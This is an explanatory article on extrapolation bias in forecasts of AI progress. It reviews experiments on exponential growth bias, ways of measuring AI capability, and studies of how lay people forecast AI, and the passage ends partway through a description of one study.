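# Extrapolation bias in forecasts of AI capability progress

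## What extrapolation bias is and how AI progress is measured

Extrapolation bias is a systematic error in one direction when people extend a past trend into the future. Given the series 10, 20, 40, a forecaster who adds the last increment expects 60 next, and one who doubles the last value expects 80. Neither answer can be called an error without knowing what produced the series. If the numbers count bacteria in a fresh culture, 80 is the better guess. If they count machines in a factory whose fitters can install at most 20 a month, 60 is the better guess. If they are percentages capped at 100, growth has to flatten fairly soon, whatever drove it so far.

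A common criticism of artificial intelligence (AI) forecasts is that they extend past progress in a straight line and so predict too little. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) gave the example of tests of remote office work and robotics. Current systems would do very badly on such tests, and a linear extrapolation might put near-perfect scores decades or even centuries away. Erdil thought this clearly unreasonable, because past test scores have not risen in a straight line. Erdil also argued that a record of past performance contains nothing about tasks that AI cannot yet do at all. A 2016 table of AI abilities by the computer scientist Andrew Ng has no entry for programming, mathematics or image generation. A forecaster could use exactly the right curve and still miss all three, so this problem is separate from extrapolation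 bias.

### Linear, exponential and logistic growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period: y(t) = a + bt, where a is the starting value, b the amount added and t the number of periods. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period: y(t) = a·gᵗ, with g greater than 1. A quantity that doubles every period has g = 2. One that grows by 9% a day has g = 1.09, so it doubles about every eight days. Exponential growth can be slow. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, call the belief that it is always fast a popular and dangerous misconception, because people who hold it may fail to recognise an exponential process in its slow early stages.

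Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives log y(t) = log a + t·log g, which is a straight line with slope log g. Exponential growth therefore looks straight on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. For example, the step from 10 to 20 has the same height as the step from 20 to 40. Linear growth gets less steep on this axis because each added amount is a smaller share of what is already there. "Continuing the line" is therefore ambiguous, because extending a straight line gives a linear forecast on an ordinary chart and an exponential forecast on a logarithmic one.

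A logistic curve, also known as a sigmoid, rises almost exponentially at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. Its formula is y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t−m))), where K is the ceiling, r sets the speed and m is the time at which the curve reaches half of K. With a ceiling of 100, a start at 1 and r chosen so that the values nearly double at first, the curve runs 1, 2, 3.9, 7.5, 13.9, 24.4, 39.3, 56.4, 72.1, 83.8. The gains are largest around the halfway mark and then shrink. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, note that adding a damping term to the equation for exponential growth produces this curve, and that nobody can tell its early stretch from an exponential one.

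One form of extrapolation bias has had its own name and literature since the 1970s. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant factor per period. The economists Stango and Zinman, whom *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes, were more specific and defined it as a tendency "to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". Schonger and Sele set out several formulas for how far a person's belief falls short, among them one by Levy and Tasoff:

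b(t) = α·κ(1+ρ)ᵗ + (1−α)·κ(1+ρt)

Here κ is the starting value, ρ the growth rate, and α a number between 0 and 1. A person with α = 1 has correct beliefs about growth, while a person with α = 0 assumes simple interest, in which the quantity grows each period by a fixed share of the original amount. For a quantity that starts at 10 and doubles each period, the true value after three periods is 80, the simple-interest belief is 40, and a person halfway between the two answers 60. Someone who sees 10, 20, 40 and adds the last increment also answers 60. The formulas describe only people's answers, and different reasoning can lead to the same answer.

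### Three yardsticks for a forecast

Judging a forecast too low requires something to compare it with. The strictest comparison is with the rule that generated the data, but this is possible only when an experimenter wrote the rule, so it can't be done for AI progress. Schonger and Sele told some of their participants that 974 people have an infection and that the number grows by 9% a day, which makes the correct count after 30 days 12,923. Harvey and Reimers computed each series from a mathematical function, added random noise, showed people 50 points on a graph and asked for the next eight. They didn't tell participants the function, but they knew it themselves and could measure how far each forecast strayed from it.

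Outside the laboratory, researchers can compare a forecast with the trend fitted to the data available on the day the forecast was made. This is fair to the forecaster, who could have fitted the same trend, but the result can depend on which type of curve is fitted. The best-fitting straight line through 10, 20, 40 reaches about 53 in the next period, while the exponential curve reaches 80, so a forecast of 60 is above one trend and below the other. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, point out that trend extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict either a breakthrough or a plateau.

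The remaining yardstick is the eventual outcome. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, used it for the COVID-19 pandemic. They gave people some weeks of real case numbers, asked them to predict the numbers some weeks later, and defined prediction bias as the systematic error in those predictions. Outcomes matter most to anyone who has to act on a forecast, but they depend partly on luck. A single miss is therefore weak evidence of bias, which shows only when many forecasts miss in the same direction. This condition is hard to meet for AI because one new training method can raise results on twenty different tests at once. If twenty forecasts miss for that reason, they are much closer to one independent miss than to twenty.

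The same forecast can pass one of these comparisons and fail another. Harvey and Reimers call it trend damping when people forecast below a rising trend line or above a falling one. Damping is an error on simulated series built so that the trend continues, but it tends to help on real series. Harvey and Reimers cite a comparison by Gardner and McKenzie, who tested two versions of a statistical forecasting method on 1,001 real series, one that continued the trend and one that damped it. The damped version did better at longer range, and a later comparison on 3,003 series confirmed the result. Someone who habitually forecasts a little below a rising fitted trend would therefore look biased when compared with the rule or the trend, but fairly sensible on average when compared with the outcome.

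Extrapolation can also underestimate AI progress. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, had set a record on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, scoring higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. Even a forecaster who followed that trend exactly would have predicted too low a score.

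### Overconfidence, ignorance and a reasoned expectation of slowing

A forecast that turns out too low need not come from extrapolation bias, and three other things are easy to mistake for it.

Overconfidence in forecasting means giving ranges that are too narrow. Suppose one person expects 60 and is 90% sure of a value between 58 and 62, while another expects 60 and gives a 90% range from 35 to 110. If the value turns out to be 80, both central forecasts were too low by the same amount, but only the first person's range was too narrow. People whose forecasts miss high as often as low can still be overconfident if their ranges are too tight. Counting how many outcomes fall inside the stated ranges tests for this. Overconfidence can also mean, more loosely, an inflated view of one's own skill. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* reports that many non-experts overrate their ability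 to estimate exponential growth, but this belief does not determine how wide a range they would give.

Forecasters who don't know current AI performance start from the wrong level. Suppose a series doubles every period and now stands at 40. A forecaster who last looked one period ago, and believes it still stands at 20, will predict 40 for the next period. That is half the correct figure of 80, even though the forecaster reasoned correctly about growth. A poll can check for this error by asking for the present value before asking for a future one. Errors about the level and errors about the shape of growth do not always point the same way. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked people for the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The guesses rose in an almost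 straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Participants had the shape wrong, but anyone who looked only at their guesses for the early days would have concluded that they exaggerated the epidemic.

A reasoned expectation of slowing is harder to separate from extrapolation bias, because it can produce the same forecast. One person might say 60 because they missed that the series doubles, while another sees the doubling but says 60 because they expect food, money or customers to run short. Harvey and Reimers think that a good deal of trend damping comes from this kind of expectation. In nature, growth accelerates while resources are plentiful and slows when demand outpaces them, and they cite S-shaped growth in animal populations, tumours, the spread of technologies and energy consumption. People used to such series have good reason to lower their forecasts.

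This defence is limited, because a slowdown on average across thousands of series does not show that a particular series is about to slow. A forecaster who predicts a slowdown in AI every year and is wrong every year has made a one-sided error, judged by outcomes, however good the reasons sounded. But the two kinds of forecaster would still need different things to change their forecasts. A lesson in compound growth might correct someone who overlooked the doubling, while someone who doubts it will continue already knows the arithmetic and needs evidence about whatever is supposed to run short.

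### Benchmark scores, time horizons and capability indices

All of this presupposes a number to forecast, and for AI there are three common kinds.

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test tasks that an AI system solves, between 0% and 100%. The usable range is often narrower. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that random guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question, and that mistakes in a test can keep even a perfect system below 100%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, Sarma and colleagues give a score of 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, up from roughly 8% for OpenAI's earlier model o1. The 37% figure dates from early 2026, before the release of several stronger models.

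A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. The non-profit METR, which evaluates AI systems, explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks, fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system can work alone, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. In May 2026 METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours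 are unreliable on its existing tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), followed on 20 November and adds far longer and more open-ended tasks.

Equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. Part of any early surge in time horizons may reflect this flat stretch.

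A capability index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so AI systems can still be compared after any single test becomes too easy. Ho and colleagues give each system a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and α (unrelated to the α in the formula for biased beliefs) sets how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. A system whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. The method then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce the known scores, of which the original paper used 1,324. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* grew out of this work and uses a rescaled range. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, has since changed the statistics to give better-justified margins of error. The index's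 points are not percentages. In November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. A single total also hides differences between fields. Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, it scored 170 on mathematics alone but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

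Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the measure. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best systems rose by a steady 0.55 units a year on their original scale, which is linear growth. They also found that capability tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly closely, so a gain of 0.55 units corresponds to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long. If that relation holds, a forecaster who adds 0.55 units every year is making the same forecast as one who multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 every year.

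## How people continue a growing series in experiments

In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria published what appears to be the first experiment on how people continue an exponential series. Participants saw five numbers, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and had to estimate by intuition what the number would be some years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five more steps take the series to about 22,000. Wagenaar and Sagaria reported that 90% of participants gave less than half the correct value.

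### The founding experiments

A participant could understand how the series grows, slightly underestimate the rate, and still answer with less than half of 22,000. For example, multiplying five times by the ratio of the first two numbers, 7 to 3, gives only about 10,200. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of how participants were thinking. By January 2022, at least 320 later works had cited the experiment, and it had received only limited criticism.

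Wagenaar and Sagaria fitted a formula to the answers. Suppose the true series multiplies by e^b at each step, where e is about 2.72 and b sets the speed (b = 1 for the series above). Participants answered as though the multiplier were αe^(βb), where β is the share of the growth rate that a person takes into account and α is a general readiness to give large numbers. For an accurate forecaster, both equal 1. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, put β at about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and about 0.04 for those who saw graphs.

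With α at 1, those values give forecasts of about 400 from the numbers and 180 from the graph. Adding the last increment, 93, five times gives 613, so many participants forecast less than a linear extrapolation from the last two points. Raising α slightly, to 1.1, increases the forecast from the numbers to about 650, but no plausible value brings it near 22,000.

Seeing more data points did not improve students' forecasts of exponential growth in Wagenaar and Timmers's *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. They showed 128 psychology students at Leiden the same growth process, from 3 to 148, as three, five or seven numbers. The students had 20 seconds to forecast its value after the same length of time again, if it continued unchecked. The correct value was about 8,100. Based on the equations that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted, the forecasts were about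 780 for students who saw three numbers, 440 for those who saw five and 320 for those who saw seven.

If anything, the scoring was lenient. It assumed four further steps after the five yearly observations, but "another five years" means five. Taken literally, the wording makes the correct value about 22,000 again, so the students were even further off.

These experiments used small samples of students working against the clock, and one laboratory in the Netherlands produced much of the early work. But later studies have found the same shortfall in many other settings, including retirement saving, loans and epidemics. In later experiments with scattered points on a graph, people continued straight trends accurately but exponential ones too low, even when they answered by pointing instead of giving a number. Teichman and Zamir (2022), who reviewed the literature for lawyers, call the evidence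 wide and robust. The finding does not depend on the 1975 experiment, although the exact size of the error in that experiment may not apply to other tasks.

### Formulas for the size of the bias

Economists have mostly used formulas with a single parameter. Stango and Zinman's version shortens the time over which growth compounds. A person believes that one unit growing at rate i for t periods becomes (1 + i)^((1−θ)t). The belief is correct when θ = 0, and the person expects no growth when θ = 1. This is Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula with α fixed at 1 and β equal to 1 − θ.

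Levy and Tasoff let a person compound part of each period's growth and simply add up the rest:

perceived growth = ∏(1 + α·i) + Σ(1 − α)·i

The product and the sum both run over all periods. This α measures accuracy, not a tendency to give large numbers. For seven doublings from 1, i is 1 in each period, so the formula becomes (1 + α)⁷ + 7(1 − α). A person with α = 1 correctly expects 128. With α = 0, the product is 1 and the sum is 7, so the person expects 8. With α = 0.5, the product is about 17.1 and the sum is 3.5, so the person expects about 20.6.

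The weighted average that Schonger and Sele attribute to Levy and Tasoff matches this only at the two extremes. It averages the correct value and the simple-interest value, so someone halfway between the extremes expects 68.

| Belief about seven doublings from 1 | No bias | Halfway | Full bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stango and Zinman | 128 | 11.3 | 1 |
| Levy and Tasoff, product plus sum | 128 | 20.6 | 8 |
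| Weighted average in Schonger and Sele | 128 | 68 | 8 |

A parameter of one half can therefore mean a belief of 11, 21 or 68, so readers can't compare estimates from different papers without checking which formula each one uses. The formulas also differ in which answers they allow. Under Levy and Tasoff's formula, a person with α between 0 and 1 never expects less than simple interest, which economists treat as full bias. Many people give lower answers than that. For example, a participant in the 1975 experiment with β at 0.20 and α at 1 would have expected seven doublings to turn 1 into about 2.6, while simple interest gives 8.

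### Borrowing and saving

Exponential growth bias has been easiest to connect with behaviour in household finances. In *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?*, Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022) summarise Stango and Zinman's findings that people with the bias underestimated the interest rates on short-term loans and the benefits of long-term saving, and that those with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less.

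Someone who ignores compounding and repayment will underestimate the cost of a loan, though this result is less obvious than the one for savings. Suppose a borrower repays a $1,000 loan in twelve monthly instalments of $100. The interest comes to $200, which looks like 20%. But the borrower repays part of the principal every month and on average owes only a little over half of it during the year, so the true annual rate is about 35%.

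The link between bias and borrowing is a correlation. People who misjudge compound interest may also differ in schooling, income or patience, any of which could affect how much they borrow. The link still shows that the error also occurs outside an artificial task with a 20-second limit.

In the first experiment of *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years and so grossly underestimated the final balance. Misjudged compounding may not explain the whole shortfall, because Timmons and McGowan (2024) found that people systematically tend to underestimate totals even when amounts simply add up. An experiment therefore has to include a linear task to separate the two errors.

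### Why people fall short

One explanation is that people extend a growing series in a straight line. Fansher and colleagues call this the illusion of linearity, a habit of applying linear models where they don't apply. This explanation fits the savings experiment well, and it fits the finding that people accurately continue straight trends on a graph.

Falling series are a good test of whether people extrapolate in a straight line. Timmers and Wagenaar gave Dutch students series that declined exponentially from 1971 to 1975 and asked some of them to forecast the value in 1980. One series began at about 25,000 and lost roughly 60% a year, so its last two values were about 1,680 and 683. A straight line through those two values falls below zero within a year. The formula fitted to the students' answers gives a median forecast of about 24, while the correct value is between 7 and 8. The students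 therefore underestimated the decline, whereas linear extrapolation would have greatly overestimated it.

The students also forecast falling series much better than people forecast rising ones. Their median forecast was off by a factor of about three, whereas someone with β at 0.20 and α at 1 would miss a rising series of the same speed by a factor of about 37. The best quarter of the students answered correctly. Timmers and Wagenaar attribute the improvement to the range of possible answers, since a falling series can't go below zero and has covered most of its distance by the last number shown, while a rising series still has nearly all of its distance to go.

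Timmers and Wagenaar concluded that people correctly see that a series grows by a constant factor but underestimate that factor. They proposed that people estimate it from the first few differences between neighbouring numbers, then apply their low estimate consistently. When Wagenaar and Sagaria asked for forecasts year by year, participants did use the same multiplier at each step.

Jones disagreed, arguing that people fit a polynomial, a curve built from powers such as x² and x³, which bends upwards but eventually falls behind any exponential. The experiment with three, five and seven numbers tested this, because a longer series allows a polynomial with higher powers, which grow faster. The simplest polynomials through the data would have given forecasts of 737 from three numbers, 2,625 from five and 4,035 from seven. People's answers matched the polynomial for three numbers but fell as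 numbers were added, when they should have risen if Jones was right.

Jones argued his case again in 1984. Keren (1984) replied in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model* that the underestimation was well documented but the mental process behind it was unclear, and it remains unclear. Results from more recent experiments with noisy graphs are consistent with people sometimes mistaking an exponential curve for a quadratic one, which is closer to Jones's view than to his opponents'. However, people may well reason differently about graphs than about numbers.

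Anchoring is a simpler explanation, but experiments have found evidence against it. In anchoring, a person starts from the last value shown and moves up too little. The forecast of 180 from a graph that ended at 148 looks very much like this. If anchoring were the main cause, however, forecasting year by year should help, since each answer gives the person a new and higher starting point. Wagenaar and Timmers report that it made no difference to β. Harvey and Reimers found stronger evidence against anchoring in their experiments on trend damping. When a trend was shallow or already slowing, people forecast beyond it, which too little movement from the last value cannot produce.

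Harvey and Reimers instead attribute damping to people's experience of growth that fades. The same experience can also explain why people expect shallow trends to be steeper than they look.

The older experiments limit how much damping can explain. Wagenaar and Timmers told participants to assume that the process went on uninhibited, and Timmers and Wagenaar gave a similar instruction. Anyone who took this seriously had no reason to expect a slowdown, yet forecasts for rising series were still too low by a factor of ten or more. Perhaps participants did not take the instruction seriously, or the habit is too ingrained for one sentence to override. Either way, a deliberate judgement that growth would soon slow is a poor explanation for errors of that size. It is a much better explanation for smaller errors, such as a forecast of 60 after 10, 20, 40, than for a forecast of 400 when the answer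 is 22,000.

### When people extrapolate too far

In other experiments, people make the opposite mistake. Landier, Ma and Thesmar (2018), in *New Experimental Evidence on Expectations Formation*, asked more than 1,600 people to forecast a series in which each new value is a fixed share, ρ, of the last one, plus a random shock. A lower ρ makes the effect of a shock fade faster. If ρ is 0.6 and the series stands at 50, the best forecast is 30 for the next value and 18 for the one after.

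Landier and colleagues showed participants 40 past values and then had them make forecasts for 40 rounds, revealing the true value after each. They paid participants for accuracy. In most versions, participants earned 100 points for a perfect forecast, 75 for a miss by 5, and nothing for a miss by 20 or more.

About 90% of participants in the main experiment scored worse than a statistical routine that fitted a line to the past data, and their scores were on average 26% lower. Participants overestimated how long recent shocks would last. They also held on to their own earlier forecasts, which sometimes had the opposite effect, but over-extrapolation was the larger error. They improved little over forty rounds of feedback. The error was about as large among engineering and computer science students at MIT as among the general public, and was the same whether the instructions described the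 series as random or compared it to inflation or economic growth.

People underestimate trends that compound but overestimate how long a fading shock will last, so they have no general tendency to extrapolate too little. Both errors are consistent with forecasters who adjust to the series they see, but not enough. Landier and colleagues found that fixed rules that ignored the true process fitted the forecasts badly, so participants had learned something about how long shocks lasted. In the exponential experiments, β was usually low but above zero, and faster growth raised the forecasts somewhat.

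Applying a laboratory result to a real series is risky without knowing what kind of series it is. A sudden jump could be a shock that will fade or the next step in compound growth, and people typically err in opposite directions in the two cases.

### Tables, charts and doubling times

The way an experimenter presents a series can greatly change people's answers. The fitted values of β from the 1970s suggest that people extrapolate better from numbers (β = 0.20) than from graphs (β = 0.04). During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could test this on a series that people cared about.

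On 28 March 2020, Fansher and colleagues showed American adults a mock news article that gave five weekly totals of COVID-19 cases in a line graph, a table or the text. Participants forecast the totals three, six and nine days ahead. Across three such experiments with 1,565 people, those who saw a table made more accurate forecasts than those who saw a line graph, but were less confident. Banerjee and colleagues also found a smaller bias with raw numbers than with graphs.

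In Fansher and colleagues' first study, 400 of the 1,198 people recruited forecast that the total number of cases so far would go down, which is impossible. Most of these forecasts were below 1,000, so many people may have thought the question was about new cases. The researchers excluded these forecasts, along with any that were more than ten times the last figure shown. Without these exclusions, the measured bias would have been much larger, but part of it would have come from people misreading the question.

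Tables are better than graphs only for some kinds of data. Fansher and colleagues cite a 1984 review in which tables worked better in 12 studies, graphs worked better in seven, and ten found no difference. Another comparison found that graphs were better for series with a trend and tables for series without one. The advantage of tables seems specific to steep growth, where a line graph squashes the early values against the axis and readers have to rely on the last few points.

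Logarithmic charts help people avoid underestimating exponential growth because they show it as a straight line, which people continue well. In the experiments with noisy graphs, people underestimated growth less when the graph used a logarithmic scale or showed a clean curve instead of scattered points. A training experiment with logarithmic scaling found no difference between groups before the training, but people with more mathematical education learned more from it.

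Schonger and Sele found a much smaller bias, even without a chart, when they described growth by its doubling time instead of its growth rate. Their example from the previous section, 974 infections growing at 9% a day, shows why. Someone who ignores compounding adds about 88 cases a day and expects 3,604 after 30 days, when the correct figure is 12,923. But growth of 9% a day also means that cases double about every eight days. Three doublings give 7,792 by day 24 and a fourth gives 15,584 by day 32, so someone who only multiplies by two can tell that the day-30 figure lies between them.

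Asking for a date can also help. Timmers and Wagenaar asked one group of students when a falling series would reach a certain level, instead of what level it would reach by 1980. The correct answer was always 1980, and even students who did worse than three quarters of the group typically said 1980 or 1982. The experiment did not test date questions with rising series, which give people the most trouble.

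These comparisons don't show that exponential growth is the right forecast outside the laboratory. Fansher and colleagues mention that confirmed cases in the United States rose from 75 on 1 March 2020 to 7,038 on 18 March, doubling every 2.6 days. At that pace the total would have reached about 1.9 million on 8 April, but the actual count was under half a million. Someone who compounded the growth correctly for those three weeks would have overestimated the total by a factor of about four, the opposite of the error people made in the experiments.

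### Whether knowing about the bias removes it

People who know about the bias still show it. According to Fansher and colleagues, Schonger and Sele's participants knew, when asked, that people tend to underestimate exponential growth, but they underestimated it anyway. This is not very surprising, because someone who knows that forecasts are usually too low still doesn't know how much to raise their own, and the correction needed can be a factor of two or a factor of fifty.

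Many people also do not suspect that their answer is wrong. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), written with the pandemic in mind, reports that people grossly underestimate exponential growth and are overconfident in their judgement. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) examined whether people know what sort of help they need. They separated arithmetic problems, which a pocket calculator can solve, from conceptual ones, such as misunderstanding compound growth in general. Participants could pay for help with the arithmetic, but the amount they were willing to pay was barely related to how much the help would have benefited them. In another paid experiment, people offered an average of $4.59 to use a spreadsheet that did not improve their answers.

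Direct instruction has worked better than general awareness. Early in the pandemic, Lammers, Crusius and Gast told some participants about the error and instructed them to avoid it. Those participants gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and were more willing to support social distancing. Higher estimates are more accurate when the series keeps compounding, as it did in their task.

Timmers and Wagenaar report that experience with rising series mostly increased α, the readiness to give large numbers, rather than β, the sensitivity to how fast the series was growing. Practised participants came closer to the correct values because they gave larger numbers and the correct values were very large. They would presumably have given large numbers for a slow series as well. A test of whether training works therefore needs to include some series that grow slowly or level off. Otherwise, forecasters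 who have only learned to give larger numbers could appear to have learned to tell fast growth from slow.

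## Experiments that ask people how fast AI will improve

Few experiments have directly tested how people extrapolate AI progress, and one researcher ran most of those described here. For his doctoral dissertation at the University of Utah, *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle (2018) ran six online studies, each with 213 to 909 Americans. He expected exponential growth bias to make people underestimate what AI can already do and how fast it will improve. He also expected motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what one wants to be true, to make people reject unpleasant conclusions about AI.

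None of the six studies showed participants a series of past AI results and asked them to continue it. Two asked for dates and gave no information about growth. A third gave a rule for growth, but the rule applied to money in a bank. The other three mostly asked how much people agreed with statements about the future.

Meikle and Bonner, the chair of Meikle's dissertation committee, returned to the subject in *Unaware and Unaccepting*, a 2024 journal article. According to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, several hundred Americans in two experiments rejected unpleasant implications of fast progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. This matches the dissertation's fourth study. But one sample question, which is not in the dissertation, measures an attitude rather than a forecast by asking people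 to imagine AI as intelligent as humans in 20 years and say how positive they feel about it.

### Dates for tasks that AI could already do

In September 2017 Meikle asked 213 people in what year they thought "computers/robots" would be able to do, or had already done, each of twelve tasks. Participants could also answer "never". Meikle judged that AI had already done four of the tasks, which would make any future date for those wrong.

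The median answer was 2020 for each of beating a person at matching images, beating a professional at poker and checking legal documents for errors. Meikle dated these achievements to 2015, 2017 and 2017, respectively. The median answer for identifying types of cancer was 2030, and Meikle dated that achievement to 2016. Between 5% and 15% of participants said that computers would never do these things. Meikle reported no significance test or effect size beyond these figures.

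Most participants were therefore wrong about what AI could do, but the study can't show why. The program Libratus beat four professional poker players in a 20-day tournament in 2017. Someone who missed the news and guessed 2020 was wrong about what AI could already do, but may not have misjudged how fast it was improving. The "never" answers are even harder to attribute to extrapolation bias, because someone who extrapolates progress in a straight line would still expect AI to reach any fixed level eventually. A person who thinks a computer will never find mistakes in a contract doubts that progress will lead to that ability.

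Meikle's date for the cancer task is also open to dispute. The task was to identify the type of cancer, but his example is IBM's Watson, which proposed the same treatments as doctors in 99% of 1,000 cancer cases. For the other tasks, the typical answers were three to five years too late.

### Lay forecasts compared with expert forecasts

In Meikle's second study, 388 people forecast future progress, again without any growth information. Each person gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of one of two milestones that experts had also forecast some years before. One was high-level machine intelligence, which can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The other was a computer passing a one-hour Turing test, which it does if a person exchanging typed messages with it can't tell whether the replies come from a human.

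Nobody knew the correct answers, so Meikle compared participants' answers with the experts' median dates. The dates for machine intelligence came from Bostrom and Müller's survey of 170 experts, and the dates for the Turing test came from 21 people whom Baum and colleagues surveyed at a 2009 conference.

| Median year for a chance of | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence, lay people | 2021 | 2040 | 2055 |
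| Machine intelligence, experts | 2022 | 2045 | 2075 |
| Turing test, lay people | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Turing test, experts | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |

Lay people gave earlier dates than experts in five of the six comparisons and the same date in the sixth. Meikle had predicted that lay people would give later dates. He ran no significance test because he didn't have the experts' individual answers.

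Meikle acknowledges that the timing weakens the comparison, since the experts answered between 2009 and 2013 and the lay people in 2017. Some of the difference may reflect AI progress in between. The result also doesn't show that lay people expected too much, since the experts may have expected too little. But it is evidence against the idea that the general public is especially prone to underestimate future AI.

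The answers also varied widely with the question. In the first study, the median participant expected computers to be able to organise a fundraiser in 2050. In the second, people from the same recruitment website gave an even chance that AI would do most human professions by 2040. The two answers seem unlikely to come from extrapolating the same trend.

Meikle also ran a pilot survey in which lay people did give later dates than an expert. He asked 100 people when self-driving cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States, and the median answer was 2055. Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, had given him a date of 2025 or 2030 and called himself more pessimistic than most experts. Self-driving cars were nowhere near that share at the end of 2025, so Russell's earlier date was too optimistic. But the share also depends on laws and on how quickly people replace their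 cars, so it is a poor measure of what AI can do.

### A bank deposit in place of AI

In the third study, Meikle told participants the growth rule. He asked 455 people to imagine that a bank gave them $1 to deposit and paid a fixed return every year. Each person saw one of six rates, with the balances for the first three years as examples. They then guessed the balance after 20 and 40 years without a calculator or scratch paper. The correct balance after t years is (1 + i)ᵗ dollars, where i is the annual rate.

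| Annual growth | Correct after 20 years | Answered too low | Correct after 40 years | Answered too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 61.0% | $45.26 | 79.2% |
| 25% | $86.74 | 79.5% | $7,523 | 87.7% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 97.6% | $11.1 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | 92.3% | $1.10 trillion | 94.9% |
| 250% | $76.1 billion | 98.6% | $5.79 sextillion | 98.6% |
| 500% | $3.66 quadrillion | 98.6% | $13.4 nonillion | 94.5% |

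Meikle concluded that people become less accurate as growth gets faster and the period gets longer. He measured the error in dollars, which makes this result almost inevitable. Over 40 years, someone who answered $50 every time would be wrong by about $5 for 10% annual growth and by about $11 million for 50% annual growth.

The conclusion still holds if errors are measured as ratios. At 10% over 20 years, the median error was $3.73, which is the error a person would make by ignoring compounding and answering $3. That answer is too low by a factor of a little over two. At 50% over 40 years, everyone answered too low, and the median answer works out to about $135, too low by a factor of about 80,000.

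Meikle chose high growth rates because computing power has grown quickly. He says it doubles every two years, which is growth of about 41% a year, so the 25% and 50% groups are the closest match. At least 79.5% of people in those groups answered too low.

But this study tested intuitive arithmetic, not beliefs about AI. Participants knew the growth rate, knew it would never change, and were dealing with money, which has no upper limit. A person forecasting AI doesn't know the growth rate, whether it will change, or whether there is a limit, and so has to judge whether growth will continue. But a forecaster can use a calculator, as Meikle points out.

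People who know that a quantity is growing exponentially, and have time to do the sums, don't have to rely on intuition. Meikle gives the example of scientists who planned in 1990 to decode the human genome in 15 years, although at the previous year's pace it would have taken about 10,000. They expected computers to get much faster, and they finished in 13 years.

Meikle suggested that the bias in the third study explains why people in the first study underestimated current AI, but he did not test this link. People may be bad at compounding and badly informed about AI for unrelated reasons. Researchers could test the link by giving both tasks to the same people and checking whether those who most underestimate the deposit's growth also give the latest dates for AI.

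The explanation also assumes that AI abilities grow the way computing power does. Meikle gives the example of a self-driving car that is 34% as capable as a human driver and so needs only one tripling to catch up. The example holds if driving ability can keep multiplying. If the 34% is the share of test routes that the car completes, it can't go past 100%, and the last few routes may be the hardest.

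### When people see the compounded result

The fourth study came closest to asking for a forecast based on a growth rate. Meikle asked 802 people how intelligent computers were compared with humans and how quickly computers were improving. Participants could answer that one was 100, 1,000 or a million times more intelligent than the other, and that computers were improving by 1%, 25%, 50%, 100% or 250% a year. Meikle defined intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals and put no upper limit on it.

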